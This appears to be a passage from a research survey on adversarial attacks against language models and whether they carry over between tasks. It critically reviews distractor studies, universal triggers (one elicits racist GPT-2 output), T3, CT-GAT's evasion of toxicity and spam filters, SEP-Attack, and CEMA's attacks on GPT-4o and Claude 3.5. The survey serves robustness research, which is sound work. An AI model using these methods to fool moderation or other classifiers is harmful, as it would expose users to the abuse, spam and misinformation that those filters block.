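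A few distractors can cause most of the loss in accuracy. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, used passages that were on the topic of the question but did not contain the answer. They kept the input length fixed and varied the share $p$ of these hard distractors, filling the rest with easier text. In one test with a small open model, the first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy.

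Their explanation uses attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. Leaving out instructions and other text, the weight on the passage with the answer is roughly

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b}$$

where $a$ is the combined pull of the distractors, relative to the answer passage, if all are easy, and $b$ is their pull if all are hard. Suppose there are 100 distractors, and the model's raw attention scores are 9 for the answer passage, 8 for a hard distractor and 1 for an easy one. Then $a = 100e^{-8} \approx 0.03$ and $b = 100e^{-1} \approx 37$. The weight on the answer passage is 0.97 with no hard distractors, 0.21 when 10% are hard and 0.03 when all are. Removing half of the hard distractors would therefore help little.

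Text can interfere with a model's answer even when it contains no plausible false answer. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how a preceding sentence changes a model's raw score for "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is". The false statement that the capital is Munich lowered the score by 2.6, and the unrelated sentence "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently" lowered it by 2.3. The paper studied open models with at most about eight billion parameters, so the effect may be weaker in larger ones.

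The content of the added text still matters. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) compares irrelevant but tempting clauses in mathematical word problems with neutral clauses of the same length that contain the same numbers. This separates distraction from the effect of a longer input. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that the most harmful distractors in Bangla word problems concern related people or things, much like AddSent's near-miss names. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning did better than others on these problems, but still lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens.

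An attacker can also put the misleading detail in the question. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes multiple-choice questions about real news events with one detail changed, such as the person involved or the date. Grok 4 answered 70% of these questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 19%, while guessing would give about 17%. On unaltered questions, the gap between the best and worst models was only eight percentage points.

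Recent training methods take Wang and Bansal's idea of varied distractors further. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) finds that training on difficult irrelevant statements improves robustness on mathematical problems, including problems unlike those in training. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, let the distractors change as the model learns. One model plays two roles, writing a misleading hint $h$ for a problem $q$ and then trying to solve the problem despite the hint. The reward for the hint is the drop in the model's own success rate:

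$$R(q, h) = \hat{p}(q) - \hat{p}(q, h)$$

A hint that the model has learned to resist receives little reward, so the training favours new ones. Hints from a model with four billion parameters also reduced the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by roughly four to five points. The method assumes that a hint never changes the correct answer, which is reasonable when the mathematical problem stays the same. In reading comprehension, a misleading hint could be evidence for a different answer, so the same training would need a check like the last step of AddSent.

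## Can an attack method be reused on tasks it was not built for?

An attacker can reuse a method on a new task in two ways. The first is to keep the search procedure, change its objective (for example, from causing a wrong label to causing a wrong answer span), and run it on the new victim model. The second is to train a generator on successful attacks against some tasks and apply it unchanged to others. The second is harder because the generator must mislead a model whose task was not among those it was trained on. Neither requires one altered text to mislead models for several tasks at once, which is what another attack, CEMA, is designed to do.

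### Universal triggers: one search, a new trigger for each task

Most attacks alter each input separately. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked instead for a short string, or trigger, that misleads a model when placed in front of any input. The attacker solves

$$\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\big]$$

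where $t$ is the trigger, $x$ an input from the dataset, $t; x$ the two joined together, $\tilde{y}$ the output the attacker wants, and $L$ the loss.

The search begins by putting a filler such as "the the the" in front of each input in a batch. The attacker, who has the model's parameters, computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the embedding $e$ of each trigger word. Replacing that word with one whose embedding is $e'$ should change the loss by about $(e' - e) \cdot g$. As an invented example with two-dimensional embeddings, suppose $e = (0.2, 0.1)$ and $g = (1.5, -0.5)$. A word at $(-0.4, 0.3)$ should then lower the loss by about 1.0, and a word at $(0.1, 0.6)$ by about 0.4. The attacker scores the whole vocabulary this way, tries the most promising words on the batch, keeps the best and repeats with new batches.

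Wallace and colleagues describe the loss as the only part of their attack that depends on the task. For a classifier, it is the ordinary loss for the wrong label. For question answering, they put a false answer inside the trigger and add the losses for its first and last words. To attack GPT-2, an early model that continues any text it is given, they used thirty racist sentences and minimised the sum of $\log(1 - p)$ over their words, where $p$ is the probability of each word, to make such sentences more likely. Michel and colleagues had earlier maximised the same sum against translation models to make the reference translation less likely.

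| Task | Trigger | Result on a model the attacker had access to |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | "zoning tapping fiennes" | accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1% |
| Inference | "nobody", before the hypothesis | accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 89.5% to 0.03% |
| "Where" questions | ten tokens that include "new york" | the model answered "new york" 46.7% of the time |
| Text generation | six tokens | 63 of 100 continuations contained an explicitly racist statement |

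The correct output is more certain in some of the four cases than in others. For sentiment, Wallace and colleagues kept words such as "amazing" out of the added text, so a reader would still call the reviews positive. For inference, putting "nobody" in front of a hypothesis could itself create a contradiction, if the resulting sentence means anything. But adding "championship", which does not negate the hypothesis, also reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to below 1%. There was no correct continuation for GPT-2 to produce, so people had to judge its output.

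The search is the same for every task, but the triggers exploit different weaknesses. In the inference dataset, some words occur mostly in hypotheses of one class. Adding the words most typical of contradictions, such as "no" or "tv", cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1% and 4%. A similar shortcut for question answering, adding words that often surround true answers, worked only slightly better than the false answer alone. It mattered more that the false answer fitted the type of question. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the "who", "when" and "where" triggers succeeded every time. So there is little reason to expect a trigger for one task to work on another, and Wallace and colleagues name task-independent triggers as future work.

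Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, tried to make the triggers read more naturally. They kept the search but allowed only common part-of-speech patterns and penalised strings to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. One trigger, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", helped cut accuracy on positive film reviews from 91% to about 4%. But a rave review that opens with those words is mixed at best, so the correct label may have changed. An attacker who can use openly negative words hardly needs gradients. The best of some randomly drawn triggers, "pointless sooooo lifeless", cut accuracy to 11%.

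Arockiaraj and colleagues say their method extends to inference, question answering and text generation, but they tested the new triggers only on sentiment. They retrained the sentiment model on its own triggers over 100 rounds, which raised its accuracy on attacked negative reviews from 3% to 49%.

### T3: a new objective, and several other changes

*AdvCodec* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) introduced a framework that writes a new sentence for each input, and *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2020) renamed and revised it. The framework is built on a tree autoencoder, which has two networks. The encoder turns a sentence and its parse tree into vectors, and the decoder turns the vectors back into words along the same tree. The attacker changes the vectors, which can vary smoothly, instead of the words. Because the tree stays fixed, the new sentence should keep the grammar of the old one.

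The attack has four steps:

1. Choose a seed sentence. For question answering, a program turns the question into a statement with a false answer. "Who ended the series in 1989?" becomes "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989."
2. Encode the seed. One version of T3 works on the vector at the root of the tree, which represents the whole sentence. Another works on the vectors of the single words.
3. Look for a small change to the vectors that makes the victim give the wanted output.
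4. Decode the result and add it to the input. In this example, the seed became "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988."

In the third step, the attacker minimises

$$\|z^*\| + c\, f(z + z^*)$$

where $z$ stands for the seed's vectors, $z^*$ for the change to them, and $c$ for the weight given to misleading the victim. For a classifier, the objective is

$$f = \max\Big\{\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t, \; -\kappa\Big\}$$

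where $Z_i$ is the victim's score for class $i$, $t$ is the class the attacker wants, and $\kappa$ sets how far its score must exceed the others. It is the same kind of expression that *Seq2Sick* uses to force a keyword into a translation. For question answering, $f$ is the sum of two such terms, one for the position where the answer starts and one for the position where it ends.

Moving T3 between tasks requires changing more than the objective. For sentiment, the seed is a random sentence from the review, and the attacker puts the altered version at the start of the review. For question answering, the seed has to resemble the question, the new sentence goes at the end of the passage, and the decoder must keep the false answer unchanged. To avoid contradicting the true answer, Wang and colleagues also require that the new sentence share no words with the sentence that contains it. This is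 a rough safeguard, since two sentences can contradict each other without sharing any words.

The word-level version of T3 made a BERT model that predicts the star rating of Yelp reviews give the attacker's chosen rating 99.0% of the time. In one example, it copied a sentence about expecting to see "donkeys and chickens" walking around from an angry review, changed "donkeys" to "chickens" and put the altered copy at the start of the review. The prediction went from the lowest rating to the highest. Seq2Sick, with its loss adapted to classification, succeeded 97.4% of the time. When the attacker prepared the texts on another model, T3's rate fell to 49.9% and Seq2Sick's to 21.8%.

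For question answering, T3 made BERT return the chosen false answer on 43.4% of questions, compared with 1.4% for universal triggers. The comparison favours T3 because it optimises a sentence for each passage, while a trigger is fixed in advance. When T3 could also change the false answer, it cut BERT's F1 from 88.6 to 33.2, while AddSent, Jia and Liang's distractor attack, cut it to 52.6. But T3 sentences prepared on BiDAF, a model with a different design, only cut BERT's F1 to 57.6, so T3 was slightly weaker than AddSent when transferred between designs.

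People were less affected, though their accuracy on reviews still fell from 95% to 82%, and their F1 on questions from 91 to about 82. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the errors on questions to noise in combining the answers, and suspect that the longer passages also contributed. Most readers preferred the language of the sentence-level version, but it was a weaker attack. It reduced BERT's accuracy on reviews to 36%, compared with under 1% for the word-level version.

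*AdvCodec* presents its framework as easy to adapt to language tasks in general, but either paper tests only sentiment and question answering. Both tasks suit an attack that adds text, because a review usually keeps its sentiment when it gains one odd sentence, and a passage can keep its answer, as with AddSent. A translation system, however, has to translate the added sentence too, so the correct output changes with every addition. Universal triggers also add text, so they have the same problem. To attack a translation system by adding text, an attacker would need a new rule for deciding which part of the output is wrong.

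### CT-GAT: one generator for unseen tasks

Lv, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested in *CT-GAT* whether a generator trained on some tasks works on others. They assumed an attacker who sees only the victim model's final decisions and has no suitable data for training a substitute model.

Lv and colleagues took their training data from TCAB, a large collection of attacks on text classifiers. It covers two tasks, hate speech detection and sentiment analysis, with three datasets each. The attacks include TextFooler, HotFlip and DeepWordBug, and the victims were the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Each training example pairs an original text with an altered version that misled its victim. They trained BART, a sequence-to-sequence model pretrained to repair damaged text, to turn the originals into the altered versions. They set no explicit constraints on the generator, relying instead on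 the training examples, which had met the constraints of the attacks that produced them.

The attacker uses the generator to sample altered versions of a text, then tries them on the victim model until one works. Lv and colleagues tested it on BERT classifiers for five security-related tasks, with two datasets for each task. They also trained a second generator on word edits alone. The table shows success rates, and its last column gives the best result among the attacks they compared.

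| Task | Dataset | CT-GAT | CT-GAT, word edits only | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | Founta | 99.3% | 90.3% | 97.0% |
| Toxic content | Jigsaw2018 | 75.2% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| Disinformation | CGFake | 99.2% | 69.3% | 97.2% |
| Disinformation | Amazon-LB | 56.2% | 19.5% | 43.0% |
| Sensitive information | EDENCE | 88.0% | 53.0% | 90.3% |
| Sensitive information | FAS | 86.8% | 42.0% | 92.4% |
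| Misinformation | SATNews | 39.0% | 1.5% | 30.6% |
| Misinformation | LUN | 10.0% | 1.9% | 7.2% |
| Spam | SpamAssassin | 14.8% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Spam | Enron | 4.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

CT-GAT had the highest success rate on seven of the ten datasets, although its rates ranged from 4.2% to 99.3%. Poor transfer may not be the reason for the low rates, because attacks run directly on the Enron and LUN classifiers also did badly. But most of those attacks were at a disadvantage. TextFooler, for instance, normally relies on confidence scores, which weren't available in this setting.

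The high rates need just as much care, because the best result was on Founta, a dataset of toxic content, and the generator had trained on hate speech. The word-only generator kept about nine tenths of the full generator's success on the two toxic-content datasets, roughly half on sensitive information, and almost none on SATNews.

Much of CT-GAT's success on more distant tasks therefore seems to come from character edits. For example, the generator learned to put a space inside "true" and to replace letters with similar-looking ones from other alphabets. These edits break a word into unfamiliar pieces for a BERT model, whatever the model's task, and any typo generator exploits the same weakness. The word edits are better evidence that the generator learned something about language that transfers between tasks, and they transferred best to the task closest to the training data.

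Five people checked 40 pairs of original and altered texts from each of two datasets, Founta and FAS. They judged that the altered text kept its original label in 83.5% of cases on Founta and 96.5% on FAS. About a sixth of the altered Founta texts may therefore not be adversarial examples, which matters more than the attack's two-point lead over the next best one.

### Do more source tasks make a better generator?

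If edits carry over from one task to another, training on more tasks should help. Lv and colleagues tested this by training the word-only generator first on the hate speech dataset Hatebase, then on all three hate speech datasets, and finally on the sentiment datasets as well. The table shows success rates on three target datasets.

| Training data | Jigsaw2018 | Founta | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
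| Hatebase | 62.0% | 93.7% | 85.5% |
| Three hate speech datasets | 70.5% | 94.8% | 46.8% |
| Hate speech and sentiment | 73.8% | 95.8% | 52.0% |

When Lv and colleagues mixed tasks, attack success rose on two targets but fell from 85.5% to 52.0% on the third. They conclude that mixing tasks tends to improve transfer, but do not discuss the drop.

The fall came when they added more hate speech data, before they added the second task. Adding the sentiment data then raised success on all three targets by one to five points. Only this second step is relevant to transfer across tasks. The gain is small, and it may be due to the extra training examples rather than the new task.

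Another of their measurements suggests why the tweets behaved differently. They hid each word of a text in turn and recorded how much the classifier's confidence in the correct class fell. They then compared the most vulnerable fifth of the words between classifiers trained on different datasets, measuring overlap as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.52 between tweets and Hatebase, but 0.27 between tweets and Founta. Random sets would give about 0.13. If Hatebase matched the tweets unusually well, adding other data may simply have diluted it.

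Lv and colleagues take such overlaps as a sign that a generator can learn which words are vulnerable from altered texts alone. BERT's vulnerable words had an overlap of 0.51 with both RoBERTa's and XLNet's. The reported overlap between RoBERTa and XLNet is exactly 1, which would be odd for two separately trained models and may be a mistake. About 36% of the words that the generator replaced were among the most vulnerable fifth, compared with the 20% expected by chance. None of these comparisons is between models built for different tasks, such as a toxicity classifier and a spam filter, so they are weak evidence about transfer between tasks.

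All the source and target tasks in *CT-GAT* are classification tasks in which the victim model takes a whole text and returns one label. *CT-GAT* does not test its generator on tagging, parsing, extractive question answering or translation.

### Running the generator backwards

Lv and colleagues also trained a model to turn altered texts back into the originals, and used it to clean inputs before they reached the classifier. They tried it on Hatebase, which was in the training data, and on CGFake, which was not.

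| Attack | Edits | CGFake: no cleaning | CGFake: cleaned | Hatebase: no cleaning | Hatebase: cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, strongest setting | characters | 93.0% | 2.3% | 90.0% | 2.3% |
| BERT-Attack | words | 94.6% | 92.8% | 56.8% | 56.7% |
| TextFooler | words | 18.2% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| PWWS | words | 69.0% | 54.0% | 9.9% | 9.0% |

Cleaning almost eliminated character attacks on both the familiar task and the new one. It did little against word attacks, where the largest drop was 15 points, for PWWS, another synonym attack. Lv and colleagues suggest that word attacks keep making larger edits when they fail, until the text no longer resembles the subtle examples the cleaner trained on. A simpler reason may be that a misspelt word is visibly wrong, so a model can repair it without knowing what the text is for, whereas a synonym is an ordinary word that may show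 no sign of having been substituted.

### Transfer to another model of the same task

Transfer between models for the same task is a useful comparison for CT-GAT because only the victim model changes. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prepares texts on four substitute models and sends up to ten versions of each text to the victim.

The attack weights the substitute models in several different ways, so that the versions it produces don't all depend on the same model. For each weighting, it replaces words until the text differs from the original by more than the limit allows, then undoes the least useful changes until the text is back within the limit. This makes up for errors in its first estimate of which words matter. The attack then favours versions that still mislead the substitutes after a few more synonym swaps, on the theory that a text that barely fools one model is unlikely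 to fool another. This last step adds little. On news topics, it raised the success rate against BERT from 58.4% to 58.8%.

Against BERT, the attack succeeded on 99.1% of long film reviews and 93.0% of Yelp reviews. It also misled Google's commercial sentiment service on 75.3% of a sample of 100 Yelp reviews. Against three older language models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews and 32% to 42% of news items. A text counts as a success if any of its ten versions changes the prediction, so a given version is less likely to work. Still, transfer within a task can be strong when the attacker has good substitutes. Each substitute needs training data for the victim's task, and CT-GAT is appealing because it needs no substitutes.

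Another approach is to learn fixed replacement rules, which an attacker can then apply to a new text without consulting any model. Liping Yuan and colleagues, who proposed this in 2021, measured how much each replacement of one word by another lowered the confidence of a group of classifiers, and kept the replacements that lowered it most. Liu and colleagues point out that such rules are applied without regard to the rest of the sentence. Against BERT and two older kinds of network, the rules succeeded on 22% to 66% of texts, depending on the dataset and the model attacked, and did worse than SEP-Attack every time. Against the three language models, they succeeded on only 12% to 22%.

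Lv and colleagues extended the rules to several tasks. Their version succeeded on 13.2% of the Jigsaw texts, compared with 73.8% for the word-only generator trained on the same data. They also found that many words have several replacements that transfer well. A generator can vary its choice among these from text to text, while a method that always picks the best one misses the rest.

### When should an attack carry over?

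Models are more likely to share a weakness if they share pretrained parts. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues built universal triggers against one classifier and tried them on others. They compared each trigger's success rate with that of a trigger built directly against the new classifier. On Yelp reviews, triggers built against a classifier with BERT embeddings reached about 70% of the direct trigger's rate on two other designs with the same embeddings, but at most 37% on classifiers with other embeddings. On film reviews, triggers transferred well between two older kinds of embedding, GloVe and FastText, but hardly at all between either of them and BERT.

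Li and colleagues studied only one task, but their result matters for CT-GAT. All of CT-GAT's victim models were BERT models, and many of its training examples came from attacks on BERT, so it was tested on a new task but not on a new pretrained model. A test on a new pretrained model would show how much of its success depended on using the same one.

The subject matter of the texts can change as well as the model. *Learn2Weight* (Datta, 2022) studied an attacker who knows that the victim model classifies product reviews by sentiment but has only reviews of other products. The attacker trains a substitute model on those reviews, alters some of them to mislead the substitute, and submits the altered reviews to the victim.

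A book-review classifier labelled 88.0% of ordinary book reviews correctly. Its accuracy was 74.5% on unaltered magazine reviews and 39.5% on altered ones. On DVD reviews, which share fewer words with book reviews, its accuracy was 64.6% before alteration and 42.1% after. The edits therefore lowered accuracy by roughly 35 points on magazine reviews and 22 on DVD reviews, and the rest of the drop from 88.0% came from the unfamiliar products.

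Datta concludes that attacks transfer better between closer domains. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. For a classifier of magazine reviews, the paper reports two opposite rankings of the three attack domains, and only one supports the conclusion. Some edits also change the sentiment of the text, such as one that turned a "very good" workout into an "awfully okay" one.

Datta's defence, Learn2Weight, adjusts the classifier to each input. The defender makes artificial domains by perturbing the classifier's training data, then retrains the classifier on each and records how its parameters change. A second network learns to predict that change from the text alone. For each new review, this network corrects the classifier's parameters before the classifier labels the review.

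The defence raised accuracy under attack from 34–40% to 74–84%, compared with 56–66% for adversarial training. But the undefended classifiers scored only 62–74% on unaltered reviews from the attackers' domains. The defence therefore seems to help the classifier with unfamiliar products as well as with the edits, and Datta's figures don't separate the two effects. All the domains were product reviews with the same two labels, so the results show transfer across domains, which is a smaller step than transfer to a different task.

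A theory by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, does cover different tasks. It connects the transfer of attacks with transfer learning, the practice of reusing a model trained for one task on another. Let $\delta_1$ be the small change to an input $x$ that most alters the output of model $f_1$, and $\delta_2$ the change of the same size that most alters the output of $f_2$. Their first measure of how well attacks transfer from $f_1$ to $f_2$ is

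$$\alpha_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\ell\big(f_2(x), f_2(x + \delta_1)\big)}{\ell\big(f_2(x), f_2(x + \delta_2)\big)}\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the distance between two outputs. If a change designed for $f_1$ moves the output of $f_2$ by 0.3, and the best change designed for $f_2$ itself would move it by 0.5, the ratio for that input is 0.6. A second measure, $\alpha_2$, concerns direction. It is high if the shifts in the two models' outputs turn in similar ways from one input to the next.

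Liang and colleagues define knowledge transfer by how well $f_1$ can do the second task after a single linear layer is trained on top of it. They prove that high transfer of either kind indicates high transfer of the other. In their proof, the two attack measures together determine how closely a linear layer can match one model's gradients to the other's. Models with matching gradients compute similar functions, up to a term for differences in the data. If the functions are similar, the reused model will do the second task well.

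This is a reason to expect some transfer from sentiment analysis to abuse detection. Hostile wording matters to both, so a linear layer on top of a sentiment model could probably pick out many abusive texts. No linear layer would turn a sentiment classifier into a translator, so by the same reasoning an attack on the classifier should transfer poorly to translation.

However, the theory applies to edited text only by analogy, because it assumes perturbations small enough that the model's response is nearly linear, and replacing a word moves its embedding much further. Liang and colleagues also measure only how outputs change, not whether they are correct. Their measures, like the gain ratio of Henderson and colleagues, would count a translator's correct switch from "Boston" to "Austin" as an effect of the attack.

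## Can one altered text mislead a classifier, a translator and a summariser at once?

*Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents CEMA, an attack designed to find a single altered text that makes a classifier pick the wrong label, a translator mistranslate and a summariser write a bad summary. CEMA needs only the attacked system's final outputs on about 100 texts, whereas earlier multi-task attacks generally needed access to layers that the tasks share inside one model.

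### How CEMA works

1. Query the victim. The attacker sends it 100 unlabelled texts and records the output for each task, such as a sentiment label and a Chinese translation.
2. Cluster the results. A pretrained language model, mT5, turns each text and each of its outputs into a vector. The attacker joins these vectors end to end and runs a clustering algorithm that splits the 100 texts into two groups.
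3. Train a substitute model. This is a classifier that predicts a text's group from the text alone.
4. Attack the substitute. Three existing attacks on classifiers (HotFlip, FD and TextBugger) each alter the text to make the substitute switch groups. The attacker keeps the versions whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.8. This measure compares the directions of two texts' vectors and is 1 if they are the same.
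5. Choose a version. The attacker trains more substitutes, each on a random 80% of the 100 texts, and picks the version that fools the most of them.

In the last step, the score of version $j$ is $I_j + p_j$, where $I_j$ is the number of substitutes it fools and $p_j$ is the fall in the first substitute's confidence in its original answer. Because $p_j$ is below 1, it only breaks ties between versions that fool the same number of substitutes. A version that fools five substitutes with a fall of 0.3 scores 5.3 and ranks above one that fools four with a fall of 0.9, which scores 4.9.

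The attacker never tries the rejected versions on the victim, so preparing the attack takes 100 queries however many texts the attacker alters. Wang and colleagues prove that adding attack methods cannot lower the chance that at least one version works. But CEMA submits only one version, so the result also depends on the vote picking one that works. In practice, average success against the classifiers rose from about 37% with TextBugger alone to 68% with all three methods.

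### The deep-level attack hypothesis

Wang and colleagues use what they call the deep-level attack hypothesis to explain why attacking a two-way classifier should also disturb a translator. They imagine a system that performs three tasks on pictures of birds and cats: deciding whether the animal is a mammal, whether it can fly, and how many legs it has. All three answers depend on the species. An attacker could train a classifier to tell birds from cats, alter a picture of a cat until the classifier no longer recognises it, and expect the system's other answers to change too. In CEMA, the two clusters correspond to the species.

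In symbols, if $f_s$ is the substitute, $f_v$ the victim, $x$ the original text and $\tilde{x}$ the altered one, the hypothesis is that edits with

$$f_s(\tilde{x}) \neq f_s(x) \quad \text{also tend to give} \quad f_v(\tilde{x}) \neq f_v(x)$$

The comparison with animals fits classification better than translation. If you know that an animal is a cat, you know how many legs it should have, but you can predict almost nothing about a review's translation from whether the review is favourable. The translations of two favourable reviews may have no important words in common.

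The formula also requires only that the output change. A changed label for the altered picture is an error because the picture still shows a cat, but a changed translation may still be correct.

### Results on classifiers and translators

For their main tests, Wang and colleagues combined separately trained models and treated each combination as one multi-task victim. They used film-review sentences from SST5, which has five sentiment labels, and tweets from Emotion, which has six emotion labels. The table shows the share of texts that misled each classifier and the BLEU score of the translations after the attack.

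| Texts | Victim | Sentiment classifier | Emotion classifier | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | A | 73.6% | 62.3% | 0.14 (Chinese) |
| Film reviews | B | 75.7% | 64.0% | 0.18 (French) |
| Tweets | A | 80.8% | 65.4% | 0.15 (Chinese) |
| Tweets | B | 60.4% | 59.6% | 0.23 (French) |

The best competing attack on victim A's sentiment classifier succeeded on 46.1% of film reviews and used almost 65,000 queries. CEMA's lead was less consistent on translation, where three of the six competing attacks degraded the French translations of tweets more than CEMA did, although they also changed the source texts more. Against commercial services, CEMA reduced BLEU to 0.29 and 0.35 on Baidu's French translations and to 0.15 and 0.29 on Alibaba's Chinese ones. In a test with four classifiers and two translators, its success rate on the classifiers ranged from 63% to 83%.

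These figures don't measure how many texts misled the models for every task at once. For film reviews and victim A, 73.6% of the texts misled one classifier and 62.3% misled the other, so between 36% and 62% misled both. The share that also misled the translator is unknown, because Wang and colleagues didn't set a BLEU threshold for a successful attack on it.

Half of the classification results also have no correct labels to compare with. The tweets are not labelled on SST5's sentiment scale, and the film reviews are not labelled for the six emotions. For these combinations, the only evidence that an attack succeeded is that the classifier changed its answer. According to the paper's appendix, the highest figure, 80.8%, comes from one of these combinations, although the main results table labels that column differently.

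### GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and other kinds of output

Wang and colleagues also attacked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two general language models from 2024 that newer ones have since replaced. In a single prompt, they asked for a French translation, a Chinese translation and a label. As a baseline, they deleted the last letter of a random 40% of the words.

| Model and texts | Label: deletion | Label: CEMA | French BLEU: deletion | French BLEU: CEMA | Chinese BLEU: deletion | Chinese BLEU: CEMA |
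|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tweets | 14.2% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o, reviews | 15.3% | 38.6% | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.5, tweets | 17.7% | 36.8% | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5, reviews | 16.3% | 37.1% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.25 |

CEMA changed the label about twice as often as random deletion. But the comparison does not control for the size or kind of edit. A word without its last letter is usually easy to recognise, whereas CEMA may misspell or replace the words that matter most. A fairer baseline would make the same number and kinds of edits in random places. Sending the unaltered text twice would also help, because a language model may word its translation differently each time.

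The summarisation test used captions of Pokémon pictures. CEMA lowered the summariser's ROUGE score, which measures word overlap, by 47%. Stable Diffusion V2 generated pictures from the same captions, and CEMA lowered their CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches a text, by 56%. Google's translations of the captions had a BLEU score of 0.29.

These results lack a baseline and any check on the altered captions. If an edit turned a green creature into a blue one, a picture that correctly showed the new caption would match the old one less well. The results are therefore only weak evidence that CEMA can mislead a summariser or an image generator.

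### Do the clusters capture anything deep?

CEMA does not seem to depend on its clusters capturing deep properties of the texts, since better representations of meaning did not make it stronger. Wang and colleagues replaced mT5's vectors with one-hot vectors, which treat every word as unrelated to every other, so that "great" is no closer to "superb" than to "dull". Average success on the classifiers was about 68% with either kind of vector. Switching to another clustering algorithm lowered it by less than three points. They describe the effect of both choices as random.

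This casts doubt on the hypothesis but does not refute it, because the vectors also represent the victim model's outputs. Even in one-hot form, those outputs are identical for two texts with the same predicted label, so the clusters could still carry information about the classification task.

A related attack, VDBA, removes this possibility because it clusters the input texts alone and never queries the victim (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous*). It splits the texts into two groups, then splits each group again over several rounds, training a substitute model at each split. The table compares VDBA with CEMA on four classifiers. These appear to be the same in both papers, since the competing attacks have nearly identical scores in each.

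| Classifier and texts | CEMA | VDBA, three rounds | VDBA, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, reviews | 73.6% | 52.1% | 64.5% |
| RoBERTa, reviews | 75.7% | 45.0% | 58.4% |
| DistilBERT, tweets | 65.4% | 43.2% | 61.6% |
| RoBERTa, tweets | 59.6% | 42.1% | 57.9% |
| Similarity to the original | about 0.93 | 0.95 | about 0.91 |

With four rounds, VDBA came within four points of CEMA on tweets without seeing any of the victim's outputs, though it altered the texts slightly more. It also trained on all the texts under attack, while CEMA trained on only 100. CEMA kept a clear lead on film reviews, so the victim's outputs may help there. Against GPT-4o, VDBA with three rounds changed the label of 35.4% of reviews and 27.7% of tweets, three to four points below CEMA.

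With only five texts to cluster, VDBA succeeded on 27% to 45% of texts, depending on the classifier. Using one-hot vectors lowered its success rate by about 1.5 points. Wang and colleagues remark that clustering "may not play a significant role". The victim's task mattered more. VDBA misled a RoBERTa sentiment classifier on 45% of film reviews, but changed the answer of a classifier trained to sort questions by type only 19% of the time. If VDBA's edits disturbed some basic property of a text, they ought to have carried over better from one task to the other.

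A control with random cluster labels would be a more direct test. The attacker would divide the 100 texts into two groups by coin toss and leave the rest of CEMA unchanged. If the success rate stayed near 68%, the clusters would be contributing nothing, and the attack would work because enough well-placed typos and substitutions cause errors in most models. If it fell to the rate for random edits of the same size, the clusters would matter.

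Some evidence suggests that the substitutes do learn something useful. CEMA's average success on the classifiers rose from 43% with 10 queries to 68% with 100 and 81% with 2,000. If the labels were random, more texts would hardly help a substitute to predict them. However, the clusters might be predictable for a shallow reason, such as separating long texts from short ones.

### How much of the drop in BLEU comes from the edit itself?

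SST5 and Emotion are classification datasets without reference translations, so the BLEU scores presumably compare the victim model's translation of the altered text with its translation of the original. If so, an unchanged translation scores 1, and even a perfect translator loses points when the source changes.

Suppose an attacker replaces one word in a sentence, and the translator correctly changes the fourth word of its eight-word translation. BLEU combines the shares of single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences that still match:

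$$\left(\frac{7}{8} \cdot \frac{5}{7} \cdot \frac{3}{6} \cdot \frac{1}{5}\right)^{1/4} = 0.5$$

One correct change has halved the score. If the seventh word changes too, no four-word sequence matches and standard BLEU falls to zero. Longer sentences lose less, so an 18-word translation with one changed word in the middle still scores 0.84.

The criterion of Michel and colleagues would correct for this if both its parts used the same measure. It adds the similarity of the sources to the relative loss in the translation and requires a sum above 1. If the altered source in the eight-word example also has a BLEU score of 0.5 against the original, the sum is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so the attack fails, as it should. But if the source score is a cosine similarity of 0.93, typical of CEMA's texts, the sum is 1.43 and a perfect translation counts as a successful attack. A fair score for CEMA would need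 comparable measures for source and translation, or human judges.

CEMA's results with few queries suggest that the edits themselves account for much of the lost BLEU. On the open translation models, the average BLEU score was 0.22 with 10 queries, 0.18 with 100 and 0.13 with 2,000. Measured from a score of 1, a substitute trained on 10 texts lowers BLEU about nine tenths as much as one trained on 2,000. The quality of the substitute affects classification far more than translation.

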